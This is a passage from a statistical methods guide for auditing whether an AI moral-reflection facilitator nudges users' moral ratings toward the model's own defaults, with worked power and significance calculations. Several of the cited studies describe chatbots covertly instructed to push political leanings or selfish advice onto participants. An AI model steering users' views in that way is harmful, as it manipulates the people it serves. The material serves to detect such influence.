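The simplest way to test the pooled revisions is to count how many move toward the model's default. Suppose 400 users of the invented app reflect with the facilitator and change 1,200 ratings, spread evenly over the 20 questions. Of these changes, 672 (56%) go in the direction that the auditor recorded before the study. A sign test compares this share with the 50% expected if each revision were equally likely to go either way. The standard error is 50/√1,200 = 1.44 percentage points, so the observed share is *z* = 6/1.44 = 4.2 standard errors above 50%. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, a gap that large would occur in about one in 30,000 audits.

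That is probably not overwhelming evidence, because revisions probably don't always split evenly when a model has no lean, and the 1,200 revisions probably aren't independent.

### Why 50% is the wrong benchmark

A user who starts at 0 can only move up. Suppose a tenth of the revisions come from users who started at 0 on questions where the model's default is higher, and the other revisions split evenly. Then 55% of revisions would move toward the default (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50%) even if the model had no influence. This may happen because people who typed a 0 without much thought may qualify it after 20 minutes of reflection, whoever guides them, while few others move to 0. Random changes alone would not cause it in a count of every question, because as many users would move down to 0 as up from it.

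The same thing can happen away from the ends of the scale. If reflection makes people more moderate, and most users start low on a question where the default is high, most revisions will move toward the default even though the default isn't causing them.

A model's lean can also be hard to detect when users already hold views close to it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats discuss obscure political topics with GPT-3.5-turbo, which had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. On topics that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage (which has stricter grounds for divorce), Democrats who talked with the conservative version had 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift to the conservative side, compared with Democrats who talked with the neutral one. For Republicans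 the factor was 1.2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.58). Fisher and colleagues think this was probably a ceiling effect, meaning that Republicans already agreed so strongly that they had little room to move. However, Republicans who knew nothing about the topic beforehand showed no effect either. The neutral version may also have left less room for a difference, since Republicans who talked with it tended to move toward the conservative position too.

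On topics that liberals tend to support, such as laws allowing more multifamily housing, the neutral version of the chatbot moved both parties toward support, and the liberal version had no detectable further effect. An auditor would have reported a liberal lean if they tested the neutral version against a 50% benchmark, but would have detected no lean in the liberal version if they used the neutral one as the control. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether plain facts about housing would have moved people just as far.

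People also yield more readily to some kinds of moral advice than others. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisers more than AI but still moved their judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) found that deontological advice reliably increased deontological choices in nine dilemmas about sacrificing people to save others, while utilitarian advice had little effect. In a later experiment, Wolff's participants decided before receiving advice, and opposing advice was especially likely to unsettle utilitarian decisions. A facilitator that gave both kinds of consideration equal time could therefore still move more users toward deontological judgments.

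Advice in one direction can move people much further than advice in the other. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked people in the UK about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when a stranger offers $300. Participants answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one), before and after a chatbot gave advice. Among those whose chatbot had been useful in earlier exchanges, selfish advice lowered ratings by an estimated 17.6 points, and altruistic advice raised them by 6.2. Part of the reason may be that participants had more room to move toward the selfish end. In the next experiment, which used similar dilemmas, they started at 25.3 on average, three times as far from the selfish end as from the altruistic end.

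These asymmetries vary too much between studies for an auditor to take the right benchmark from the literature. Wolff concludes that altruistic advice tends to prevail over selfish advice, the opposite of what Landes and colleagues found. In Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, the deontological and utilitarian chatbots each strengthened the matching inclination by about the same amount.

The auditor therefore has to measure the benchmark with a control arm. Suppose users of the invented app who write alone also make 1,200 revisions, and 53% of them move toward the model's default. The difference is now 3 points instead of 6, and its standard error is 2.0 points because both shares are uncertain. That gives a *z* of 1.5 and a 95% interval from −1 to 7 points. The result had seemed conclusive, but the auditor can no longer tell whether there was any drift. This control also doesn't remove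 every asymmetry, because people who write alone hear no considerations from a model. The pair of oppositely steered facilitators gives some indication of how unequally users respond to those considerations.

Shares also don't reflect the number of revisions. If control users had made only 600 revisions, 56% of them toward the default, the two arms' shares would be identical, but facilitated users would have made 144 more revisions toward the default than away from it, and control users only 72 more. The facilitator also affects who revises, so comparing only revised ratings loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The main test should compare average drift scores over every question that has a direction, counting unchanged ratings as 0.

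### Revisions that come in clusters

Revisions by the same user tend to resemble one another. Someone who becomes stricter about factory farming after thinking about suffering may become stricter about hunting too. Revisions of the same question also resemble one another, because an ambiguous word or a strong argument can move many users the same way. Clustering of this kind inflates the variance of the pooled share by a factor called the design effect,

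design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of revisions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between revisions in the same cluster. The standard error grows by the square root of this factor.

In the invented app, each user makes three revisions. If the correlation within users is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, and *z* falls only from 4.2 to 3.8. But each question receives 60 revisions, so a correlation of just 0.05 within questions gives a design effect of 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95, which nearly doubles the standard error.

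| Analysis of the invented data | Standard error (points) | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 56% against 50%, all revisions independent | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| Correlation of 0.1 within users | 1.58 | 3.8 |
| Correlation of 0.05 within questions | 2.87 | 2.1 |
| Both correlations | 2.94 | 2.0 |
| 56% against 53% in the control arm, no correction for clustering | 2.04 | 1.5 |

With only 20 questions, the usual threshold of 1.96 is slightly too low, and 2.09 is safer. The result that accounts for both correlations falls short of 2.09. Adding users would not help much, because they would all answer the same 20 questions. Even with a million users, the standard error would stay at about 2.5 points if the correlation within questions were 0.05.

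A control arm removes part of this problem too. Both arms rate the same questions, so a question that drifts upward for everyone adds nothing to the difference between the arms. The facilitator's effect still varies from question to question. The auditor can ignore that variation when drawing conclusions about these 20 questions, but not about moral questions in general.

In their first experiment, Landes and colleagues showed 189 people advice on six dilemmas. To account for clustering, they fitted a model in which each participant and each dilemma had its own average. Selfish advice lowered ratings by about 13 points compared with altruistic advice, a difference 3.3 standard errors from zero. But the model didn't let the effect of advice vary between dilemmas. When the researchers tested each dilemma separately, among participants who thought the advice came from an AI, they found significant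 effects on only three. Letting the effect vary would probably have widened the margin of error.

### A regression on the models' defaults

If the auditor has randomly assigned users to several models, a regression can test whether the changes follow the models' defaults. For each user and question,

change = question effect + *g* × baseline + *b* × model's default + user effect + error.

The baseline is the user's first rating. The question effect covers anything that moves everyone's ratings of that question, such as a news story, and the user effect allows for users who raise or lower most of their ratings. The coefficient *g* captures regression to the mean and is usually negative. The audit is concerned with the coefficient *b*. If *b* is 0.1, users whose model has a default of 8 finish 0.4 points higher than similar users whose model has a default of 4.

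It is tempting to replace the baseline and the default with a single predictor, the gap between them, and report how much of the gap users closed. But regression to the mean alone makes users appear to close it. On any one question, the formula for the change expected without influence can be rearranged as

change = (1 − *r*) × (default − baseline) + constant,

where *r* is the correlation between first and second ratings. With *r* = 0.7, users will seem to close 30% of the gap to a model that has had no effect on them. The auditor could replace the default with any other fixed number and still get 30%.

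Stroke researchers have debated the same problem, because some of them predict a patient's improvement from the distance between the first score and the maximum score. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that the slope from that analysis and the slope of the final score on the first score always add up to 1, so they describe the same relationship. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* explains that the problem comes from mathematical coupling. Improvement is the final score minus the first score, so it tends to be negatively correlated with the first score whatever happened in between.

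The effect can be strong. If second ratings had the same spread as first ratings but no relation to them, the correlation between baseline and change would be −0.71, according to a formula in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*. The effect has misled medical researchers. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs seemed to show that the drugs worked best in patients with very high pressure, but the pattern disappeared under better analyses.

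Entering the baseline separately lets *g* absorb all this. The first ratings still contain error, so *g* does not measure any real pull toward the middle. But the error doesn't bias *b*, because models are assigned at random, so users with unusually high or low first ratings are no more likely to get one model than another.

Studies of advice often calculate a ratio for each person instead. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the standard version, the weight of advice, which is the change in a judgment divided by the distance from the first judgment to the advice. The ratio has the same coupling problem, and it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first judgment. If the model's default is 8.2, a user who goes from 8 to 7 scores −1/0.2 = −5, and one who goes from 3 to 5 scores 2/5.2 = 0.4. A few users like the first could determine the average. *Mixed-effects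 regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) recommends estimating the weight of advice by regression and suggests the same approach for studying attitude change. Rebholz (2023) lets the weight vary by person and topic. An auditor can let *b* vary in the same way, which gives a more realistic margin of error when a facilitator influences some questions more than others.

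The regression assumes that a default's effect grows in proportion to its distance from the user's starting position, and that may be wrong. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes earlier experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was far from their own estimates, or ignored it. Those were estimation tasks with explicit advice, so the pattern may not carry over to a facilitator's questions. But if a user who starts at 2 moves less in response to a default of 9 than to a default of 5, a single *b* will describe neither case well. The auditor can plan a second analysis that estimates the effect separately for defaults near the average user's starting position and defaults far from it.

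### Questions on which the models agree

The regression can estimate *b* only from questions where the models disagree. Suppose users of the invented app talk with either model A or model B, and both groups start at the same average.

| Question (how wrong is it to …) | Default of A | Default of B | Average change with A | Average change with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat meat from factory farms | 8 | 8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
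| break a promise to a friend to help a stranger | 2 | 6 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

On the question about the promise, B's default is 4 points higher and its users' ratings changed by 0.4 points more, so *b* is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The auditor cannot use the question about meat to estimate *b*, because both models have a default of 8. The regression assigns the whole rise of 0.5 to the question effect, whether it came from the models or from a documentary, so the test cannot detect a lean that the models share. If the models had the same default on all 20 questions, the auditor could not estimate *b* at all.

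Adding a control arm lets the regression measure the drift that the models have in common. The auditor replaces the term for the default with two others:

*d* × direction + *b* × (model's default − average default of the models).

The direction is +1 or −1, as recorded before the study, and both terms are 0 for control users. The coefficient *d* is the average drift among model users relative to the control arm, and *b* measures whether users moved further toward the particular model they used. If control users' ratings of factory farming rise by 0.3, the models' shared effect on that question is 0.2.

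Small disagreements between models are nearly as uninformative as none, because the defaults are estimated with error. If each default has a standard error of 0.2 points, *b* comes out about 4% too small when the models' true defaults on a question typically differ from their average by 1 point, and about 31% too small when they differ by only 0.3. The auditor should look for models that disagree by several points on at least some questions.

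An influence unrelated to the defaults, such as questions that happen to encourage ambition, will also not show up in *b*. The auditor can look for such an influence by comparing the models' average changes on each question, without using the defaults.

### Shuffling the model labels

The regression's standard errors rely on assumptions about how ratings vary, which are doubtful when ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and many don't change. A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions. The auditor keeps every user's ratings as they are, shuffles the labels that record which model each user talked with, and recalculates *b*. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how large *b* would be by chance if the models all had the same effect. If 137 of the shuffles give a *b* at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value is (137 + 1)/(10,000 + 1), or about 0.014. Adding 1 to both numbers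 counts the real assignment as one of the possible ones.

The shuffle has to keep each user's revisions together, because the software assigned models to users rather than to individual revisions. Shuffling the 1,200 revisions separately would understate how large chance results can be. The shuffle must also follow the original randomization. If the auditor randomized within groups of users with similar first ratings, the shuffle should swap model labels only within those groups.

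A small p-value from this test means that the models had different effects. It doesn't prove that their defaults were the reason, since one model's longer replies might happen to raise ratings on questions where its default is high. The auditor can check this by keeping each user's model fixed and shuffling the defaults among questions, for example by pairing the models' defaults on promises with the changes in ratings on lying. If the real pairing gives a larger *b* than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the changes follow the defaults question by question. The shuffle should keep closely related questions together, such as several about animals, because their ratings are likely to change in similar ways.

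### Shrinking spread and opposite shifts

A test of the average does not measure whether users become more alike. If every user moves a tenth of the way to the model's default on a question where ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation falls to 1.8 whatever the default is. The average rises by 0.3 if the default is 8 but stays at 5 if the default is 5. The auditor should therefore also compare the spread of final ratings between the arms, using the same shuffles of users to judge whether the difference could be chance. Rahman and colleagues found a shift in the average without detectable convergence.

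The limits of the rating scale can make users appear to converge when they haven't. If a facilitator would raise everyone's rating by 2 points, but users who start at 9 or 10 can't go above 10, the spread shrinks even though nobody has moved toward a common view. Counting the final ratings at 0 and 10 will usually reveal this.

Groups of users can also drift in opposite directions, so that their shifts cancel out in the average. After talking with the neutral chatbot in the study by Fisher and colleagues, Republicans tended to move toward supporting the conservative topics and Democrats toward opposing them. An auditor who checked only the overall average could have missed both shifts. To detect such shifts, an auditor can estimate the drift separately for a few groups and test whether the estimates differ.

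A comparison between groups should test the difference between their effects. The conservative chatbot had a significant effect on Democrats (a coefficient of 0.98) and no detectable effect on Republicans (0.19), but the difference of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.50, so chance could explain it.

The auditor should form the groups using only what they knew before the conversation. Fisher and colleagues also examined whether people who noticed the chatbot's bias were less affected, and found no significant difference. They caution that this comparison may mislead, because noticing comes after the conversation and could depend on what the chatbot did.

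Some opposite shifts will occur in groups that nobody thought to define, and these shifts make users' changes vary more in the facilitated arm than in the control arm. Suppose half of the invented app's users drift up by 0.4 points on every question and the other half drift down by the same amount. If noise alone gives users' average changes over 20 questions a standard deviation of 0.3, the drifts raise it to 0.5, which is easy to detect with 400 users per arm. On a single question, where noise gives a standard deviation of about 1.3, the drifts would raise it only to about 1.4.

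### Testing 20 questions separately

An auditor who finds overall drift will want to know which questions it came from. If the facilitator has no effect and the tests are independent, testing each of the 20 questions at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a question needs a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to count as significant.

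The correction would have changed one of Landes and colleagues' results. Their separate tests of the six dilemmas gave p-values of less than 0.001 for the laptop, 0.003 for a used car and 0.028 for a parking accident. With six tests the threshold is 0.0083, so the parking accident result would no longer be significant. The researchers used these tests only to choose dilemmas for the next experiment, and they dropped the parking accident because testing it properly would have cost too much. An auditor shouldn't choose questions this way, though, because drift on questions selected for having easily influenced answers will overstate drift on the app's usual questions.

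Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when questions are related, so the auditor can use the shuffles to set a better threshold. For each shuffle of users, the auditor calculates *z* for all 20 questions and records the largest absolute value. The threshold is the number that only 5% of these recorded values exceed, perhaps 2.9. Any question whose real *z* has an absolute value above the threshold counts as showing drift. The pooled test needs no correction if it is the only main test. If the auditor would also report drift based on the spread test or a subgroup, all of these tests should share the 5% chance of a false positive.

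### What to fix in advance

An auditor could analyze the same ratings with a sign test, an average drift score or a regression, include or exclude unchanged ratings, and count all users or only those who finished the conversation. Trying all of these and reporting the most striking result would produce false alarms far more than 5% of the time. Before collecting data, the auditor should publish which test is the main one, which ratings count, how the analysis will handle clustering, which user groups it will compare, and which corrections it will apply.

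The main test should be two-sided, because users can move away from a facilitator's position. In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues had a chatbot recommend the selfish option for absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. Participants became 6.9 points more altruistic. This reversal wasn't among the researchers' preregistered hypotheses, so they advise caution in interpreting it. An auditor who finds an unpredicted shift should be similarly cautious, then test for it with new users.

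The most reliable way to settle the analysis in advance is to write the code before the study and run it on invented ratings. When the real ratings arrive, someone other than the auditor can shuffle the model labels first. The auditor can then find coding errors and decide how to treat damaged records without seeing which arm moved further.

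## How many users an audit needs

The number of users an audit needs depends mostly on the smallest drift the auditor wants to detect. Detecting very small drifts takes many users, so the auditor should choose this threshold before recruiting anyone, by considering what a drift of that size would do if it affected everyone who uses the facilitator.

### The smallest drift worth finding

Suppose that ratings of factory farming in the invented app follow a bell curve with an average of 5, the midpoint of the scale, and a standard deviation of 2. A drift of 0.05 standard deviations is 0.1 points, the result if one user in ten raised their rating by one point. Among a million users, it would raise the share on the stricter side of the midpoint from 50% to 52%, or by about 20,000 people. If the average were 3 instead of 5, the same drift would raise that share from 15.9% to 17.1%, or by about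 12,000 people.

Medical researchers can sometimes ask patients how large a difference matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" at a change of 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale. Users can't set the threshold for drift this way, because drift can matter even if nobody notices it.

Researchers without such a basis often pick a round number. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 43 countries, used 0.10 standard deviations because its authors found no comparable earlier evidence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether warnings about a chatbot's politics make it less persuasive. They chose 0.15 standard deviations, about a quarter of the chatbot's persuasive effect in their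 pilot study, and say they have no scientific justification for the number. An auditor can at least convert the chosen drift into a number of people, as above, and let others judge whether 20,000 in a million is too many.

### Users per arm

If each arm has *n* users and ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For 80% of audits to clear the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting the drift equal to 2.8σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

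users per arm ≈ 15.7/*d*²,

where *d* is the drift in standard deviations. For 90% power, the 15.7 becomes 21. Because *d* is squared, detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many users.

The auditor can reduce these numbers by adjusting for users' first ratings, because much of the spread in final ratings was there before the study began. The adjustment multiplies the required number of users by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between first and final ratings (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019, *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*). With *r* = 0.7 the factor is 0.51, so the audit needs about half as many users.

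An audit that compares simple changes (final rating minus first rating) needs more users than one that adjusts for the first rating. Comparing changes multiplies the number of users needed when first ratings are ignored by 2 − 2*r*, or 0.6 when *r* is 0.7. A change score subtracts the whole first rating, including its momentary error, while the adjustment subtracts only the part that predicts the final rating. The factor for change scores is larger than the factor for the adjustment by (1 − *r*)². When *r* is below 0.5, comparing changes takes more users than ignoring the first ratings.

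| Drift (*d*) | Final ratings only | Changes, *r* = 0.7 | Adjusted, *r* = 0.7 | Adjusted, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 38 | 32 | 47 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 236 | 200 | 294 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 942 | 801 | 1,178 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,768 | 3,203 | 4,710 |

The table shows the number of users needed per arm for 80% power. Real data show similar reductions in sample size. Clifton, Birks and Clifton (2018), in *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*, used data from a trial of a breathing device for sleep apnoea, in which patients' initial and final energy scores had a correlation of about 0.7. Detecting the same benefit again would take 170 patients per arm using final scores, 112 using changes in scores, and 87 adjusting final scores for initial ones.

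An auditor who assumes too high a correlation between users' first and later scores will recruit too few users. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials. The average was 0.50, most were between 0.4 and 0.6, and they were lower over longer intervals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured a correlation of 0.66 for moral dilemmas a week apart, which is more relevant to an audit but comes from a single study. If an auditor assumes 0.7, 801 users per arm should give 80% power to detect a drift of 0.1 standard deviations. If the correlation is actually 0.5, the power is only 64%.

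A small pilot study cannot reliably establish how many users an audit needs. Walters and colleagues describe a trial of exercises for shoulder pain in which the researchers cut their target from 182 patients to 68 after a pilot suggested that scores varied less than expected and had a correlation of 0.5. Because the pilot had only 24 people, the true standard deviation could plausibly have been 40% higher than the pilot's, which would have doubled the number of patients needed.

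Clifton and colleagues also point out that the factor 1 − *r*² assumes that the first and final scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that the two arms have the same correlation and the same spread of final scores. Ratings that pile up at 0 and 10 violate the first assumption, and a facilitator that pushes some users up and others down violates the assumption of equal spread. The auditor can check how much these violations matter by simulating the audit many times with realistic ratings and counting how often it detects the drift.

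### Counting revisions

An audit that only counts which way revisions go needs a different formula. To distinguish a share of revisions from 50% with 80% power takes about

(1.4/gap)²

independent revisions, where the gap is the distance from 50% as a fraction and 1.4 is 2.8 times 0.5, the standard deviation of a single yes/no outcome. That gives about 780 revisions to detect a share of 55%, as in the pooled-test example, and 4,900 to detect 52%.

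These figures treat the 50% as known. If the benchmark comes from a control arm, it has sampling error too, and each arm needs twice as many revisions, about 1,570 to tell 55% from 50% and 9,800 to tell 52% from 50%. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used this kind of calculation to plan a comparison of chatbots' responses, and needed 796 responses per condition to tell 57% from 50%. Testing 57% against a fixed 50% would have taken about 400 responses in all.

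### More questions or more users

Twenty ratings from one user carry less information than one rating from each of 20 users. For *m* ratings per user with a correlation of ρ, the design effect gives

users = independent ratings needed × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]/*m*.

In the invented app, detecting a drift of 0.1 points on one question would take 3,203 users per arm, with the adjustment for first ratings and *r* = 0.7. Suppose that, after this adjustment, the correlation between a user's drift scores on different questions is 0.1. If each user rates five questions and the average drift is still 0.1 points, the audit needs 897 users per arm. With 20 questions it needs 464. Adding a few questions is much easier than finding thousands more users, but the benefit levels off. A hundred questions would still take 349 users per arm, and no number of questions would bring the figure below 320. Ratings on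 the added questions also have to drift about as much as ratings on the others, because including questions on which the model has no clear default would dilute the average.

The number of users needed depends heavily on the correlation, which is hard to guess. In the pilot for *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in chatbots, the correlation across each participant's rounds was only 0.011. With a correlation that low, the 20-question audit would need 194 users per arm instead of 464. But a person's moral ratings are probably more strongly correlated, so the auditor should estimate the correlation from the app's own users.

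More questions also help if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about moral questions in general. Suppose the facilitator's effect varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. An average over 20 questions then has a standard error of at least 0.2/√20 = 0.045 points, however many users take part. That is too large to detect a drift of 0.1 points, which requires a standard error of 0.036 or less. The invented app could instead draw each user's 20 questions at random from a pool of 100. Sessions would be no longer, and about 680 users per arm would be enough.

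An audit needs more users to compare groups than to measure overall drift. Detecting a difference in drift between two halves of the users takes four times as many users in total as detecting an overall drift of the same size. *DeliberationBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of six models and one of 12 policy topics, with 75% discussing the topic and 25% in a control condition, which makes 144 combinations. For every 1,000 participants in such a design, each pairing of model and topic would have about ten people in the discussion condition and three or four in the control condition. A thousand participants may be plenty for estimating an average over all topics, but they would give only a very imprecise estimate for one model on one topic.

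The auditor also has to allow for dropout by dividing the number of users needed by the share expected to finish. If a fifth of users leave, an audit that needs 464 completed records per arm has to recruit 580 users per arm. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* lost 21% of participants over three sessions, while *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which had only one session, lost 6% to 8% of each group after participants reached the assigned policy. Recruiting more users restores the lost precision but does not remove the bias that dropout can cause.

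### Three published calculations

Rahman and colleagues planned for 50 people in each of their four groups. This gave them 85% power to detect what psychologists call a medium effect, such as all three models shifting users by 0.58 standard deviations relative to the control group. That was enough to detect the shift common to the three models. But if the true gap between two of the models were 0.145 points, the largest observed, detecting it would take about 330 people per model.

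DiGiuseppe and Robison aimed for 500 people in each of four groups, to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations with 90% power. They assumed that people's first answers and other information would explain half the variation in their final answers. The formula above gives 21 × 0.5/0.15² = 467, which is nearly the same number. They planned to recruit 2,500 people so that 2,000 would remain, and ended up with 2,144.

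The assumption was optimistic. In the final data, the statistical model explained only 16% of the variation, perhaps because the study included only people who already agreed with an economic misconception, so their first answers were fairly similar. With the final groups, the power to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations was about 76%. The study still detected the effect of the warnings because it was larger than that. An audit that offered its facilitator only to users with extreme first ratings would have the same problem.

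*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* split 1,500 participants among three groups. The researchers assumed that first ratings would explain 45% of the variation and calculated a power of nearly 98% to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They also wanted to be able to show that labeling the chatbot as AI makes practically no difference to persuasion, which requires a different test.

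### When an audit finds no drift

An audit may fail to detect drift because there is none or because the audit included too few users. Researchers often overlook the second possibility. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and in almost all of them the only basis for the claim was a statistically nonsignificant result.

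The auditor should report the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true drift that the audit had a good chance of finding. For 80% power, it is about 2.8 standard errors. It depends on the audit's design, not its results, so it can't be used to judge which drifts the results rule out. Suppose the invented app's audit has 500 users per arm. The average drift score over 20 questions then has a standard error of 0.034 points, and the minimum detectable effect is just under 0.1 points. An estimate of 0.06 would not be significant, but its 95% interval would run from −0.01 to 0.13, so the results would be compatible with a drift larger than the minimum detectable effect.

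Equivalence testing can show that any drift is smaller than a bound chosen in advance, though no study can prove that drift is exactly zero. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to check whether the drift is above the lower bound and below the upper bound. If both tests succeed, the drift counts as practically equivalent to zero. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

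Suppose the auditor sets the bounds at ±0.1 points before the study, and the estimate is 0.02. The estimate is then (0.02 + 0.1)/0.034 = 3.5 standard errors above the lower bound and (0.1 − 0.02)/0.034 = 2.3 below the upper one. Both distances are more than the required 1.645, so the auditor can rule out a drift of 0.1 points or more in either direction. The first row of the table below shows this case, and the other rows show other possible results.

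| Users per arm | Estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.05 to 0.09 | No drift large enough to matter |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.22 | Drift, probably large enough to matter |
| 1,500 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.10 | Drift, but too small to matter |
| 100 | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.15 | −0.13 to 0.17 | Undetermined |

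The first and last audits have the same estimate, and neither is statistically significant, but only the first supports a claim that the facilitator is safe in this respect.

Equivalence tests need slightly more users than ordinary ones. By Lakens's figures, an audit with 80% power needs 429 users per arm for bounds of ±0.2 standard deviations and 1,713 for ±0.1, compared with 392 and 1,570 in an ordinary test. Adjusting for first ratings and averaging over questions reduce both requirements by the same proportion. But Lakens's figures apply only if the true effect is exactly zero. With 500 users per arm, the invented app's audit has a 79% chance of establishing equivalence if there is no drift, but only a 42% chance if the true drift is 0.05 points, half the bound.

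An interested party could cheat through its choice of bound. When researchers have no better basis for choosing one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is reasonable for a psychologist with a fixed budget, but it would give the companies that spend least on audits the most lenient standard. With 100 people per group, the bound would be 0.41 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on a single question in the invented app. An outside body, or at least someone other than the app's makers, should set the bound.

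*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* set equivalence bounds of ±3.7 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.15 standard deviations. The label changed persuasion by an estimated 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the result counted as equivalent. But the chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without a label, so a label that reduced persuasion by a quarter could also have fallen within the bounds. The interval excludes a reduction that large, which is a good reason to publish it along with the equivalence result.

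### Checking the results repeatedly

Checking the results every week and stopping as soon as they are significant makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. If an auditor tests all the data collected so far at five evenly spaced times, using the 5% level each time, a facilitator with no effect will trigger an alarm in about 14% of audits. With ten tests the figure is about 19%, and if the testing never stopped, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

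The simplest solution is to analyze the data once, when recruitment is complete. If the auditor needs to be able to stop early, for instance because a large drift would harm users, the O'Brien–Fleming rule from clinical trials is better. It requires very strong evidence at first and less later. With five analyses, the result must be at least 4.56 standard errors from zero at the first, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. This keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5% and requires about 3% more users than a single test.

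If an app is tested every month after its release, with new users each time, the year's twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers each month's threshold to about 0.004, and keeping 80% power then takes about 75% more users every month. An alternative that needs fewer users overall is to run a second audit with new users after any significant month, and to report drift only if the second audit finds it too.

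### Drift that looks larger than it is

When a small audit finds significant drift, it usually overstates the size of that drift. Suppose the true drift in the invented app is 0.1 points and the audit has 50 users per arm, so the standard error is 0.109. An estimate has to reach 0.21 to be significant, which is more than twice the true drift. About 15% of such audits would produce a significant estimate, and those estimates would average about 0.27. With 500 users per arm, 83% of audits would find the drift, and their estimates would be only about 11% too high on average.

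Lakens describes a case from moral psychology, though for a different purpose. In an experiment with 21 people per group, exposure to organic food reportedly made people's moral judgments harsher by 0.81 standard deviations. With groups that small, a difference of less than about 0.62 standard deviations could not have been statistically significant. In a later study with 184 people, moral judgments on a 7-point scale averaged 5.22 after exposure to organic food and 5.25 without it, and the results ruled out effects larger than 0.384 points.

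The same arithmetic applies to research on chatbots. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* had 80% power only for differences of at least 0.45 standard deviations in its first experiment, but its immediate effects of 0.90 and 0.98 are far enough above the significance threshold of about 0.35 that they are probably only slightly exaggerated. The shifts of 0.31 to 0.43 points that Rahman and colleagues found are closer to their threshold of about 0.26. If a model's true effect were 0.2 points, a study of that size would detect it about a third of the time, and the estimates that reached significance would average 0.35. The three models' results support one another less than they seem to, because all three comparisons use the same control group.

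This exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. If an auditor commits to publishing the estimate regardless of the result, it will be too high about as often as too low. Stopping early also exaggerates the estimate, because the audit ends when the estimate happens to be large. An auditor who uses published effects to plan a new study should therefore assume that the true drift may be half as large, and plan for four times as many users.

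## Auditing with conversation logs and simulated users

Sometimes an auditor can neither randomly assign users nor survey them, because the app's makers refuse or the conversations are already over. The auditor can still use the logs to estimate how users' positions changed and how the facilitator treated different positions, but logs rarely show that the facilitator caused the changes. The auditor can also have language models play the users and generate as many conversations as they can pay for, but these conversations include no real people whose minds could change.

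### Reading positions and moves from a log

Suppose the invented app had never asked for ratings, and the auditor has only its conversations. The auditor can have a second language model, the coder, read what a user wrote in the first third of a conversation and estimate, from 0 to 10, how wrong the user thought it was to eat factory-farmed meat. The coder then does the same for the last third, in a separate request so that its first answer can't influence its second. The auditor subtracts the early estimate from the late one, multiplies the difference by the direction *s* to get a drift score, and averages the scores over users.

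Many conversations won't yield a drift score because the user doesn't state a position on the same question both early and late. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) used Claude models to label the values expressed in 308,210 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. In 54.9% of them, the user never explicitly stated a value. People using a reflection app would say more about their values, but many would still not state a position at both points.

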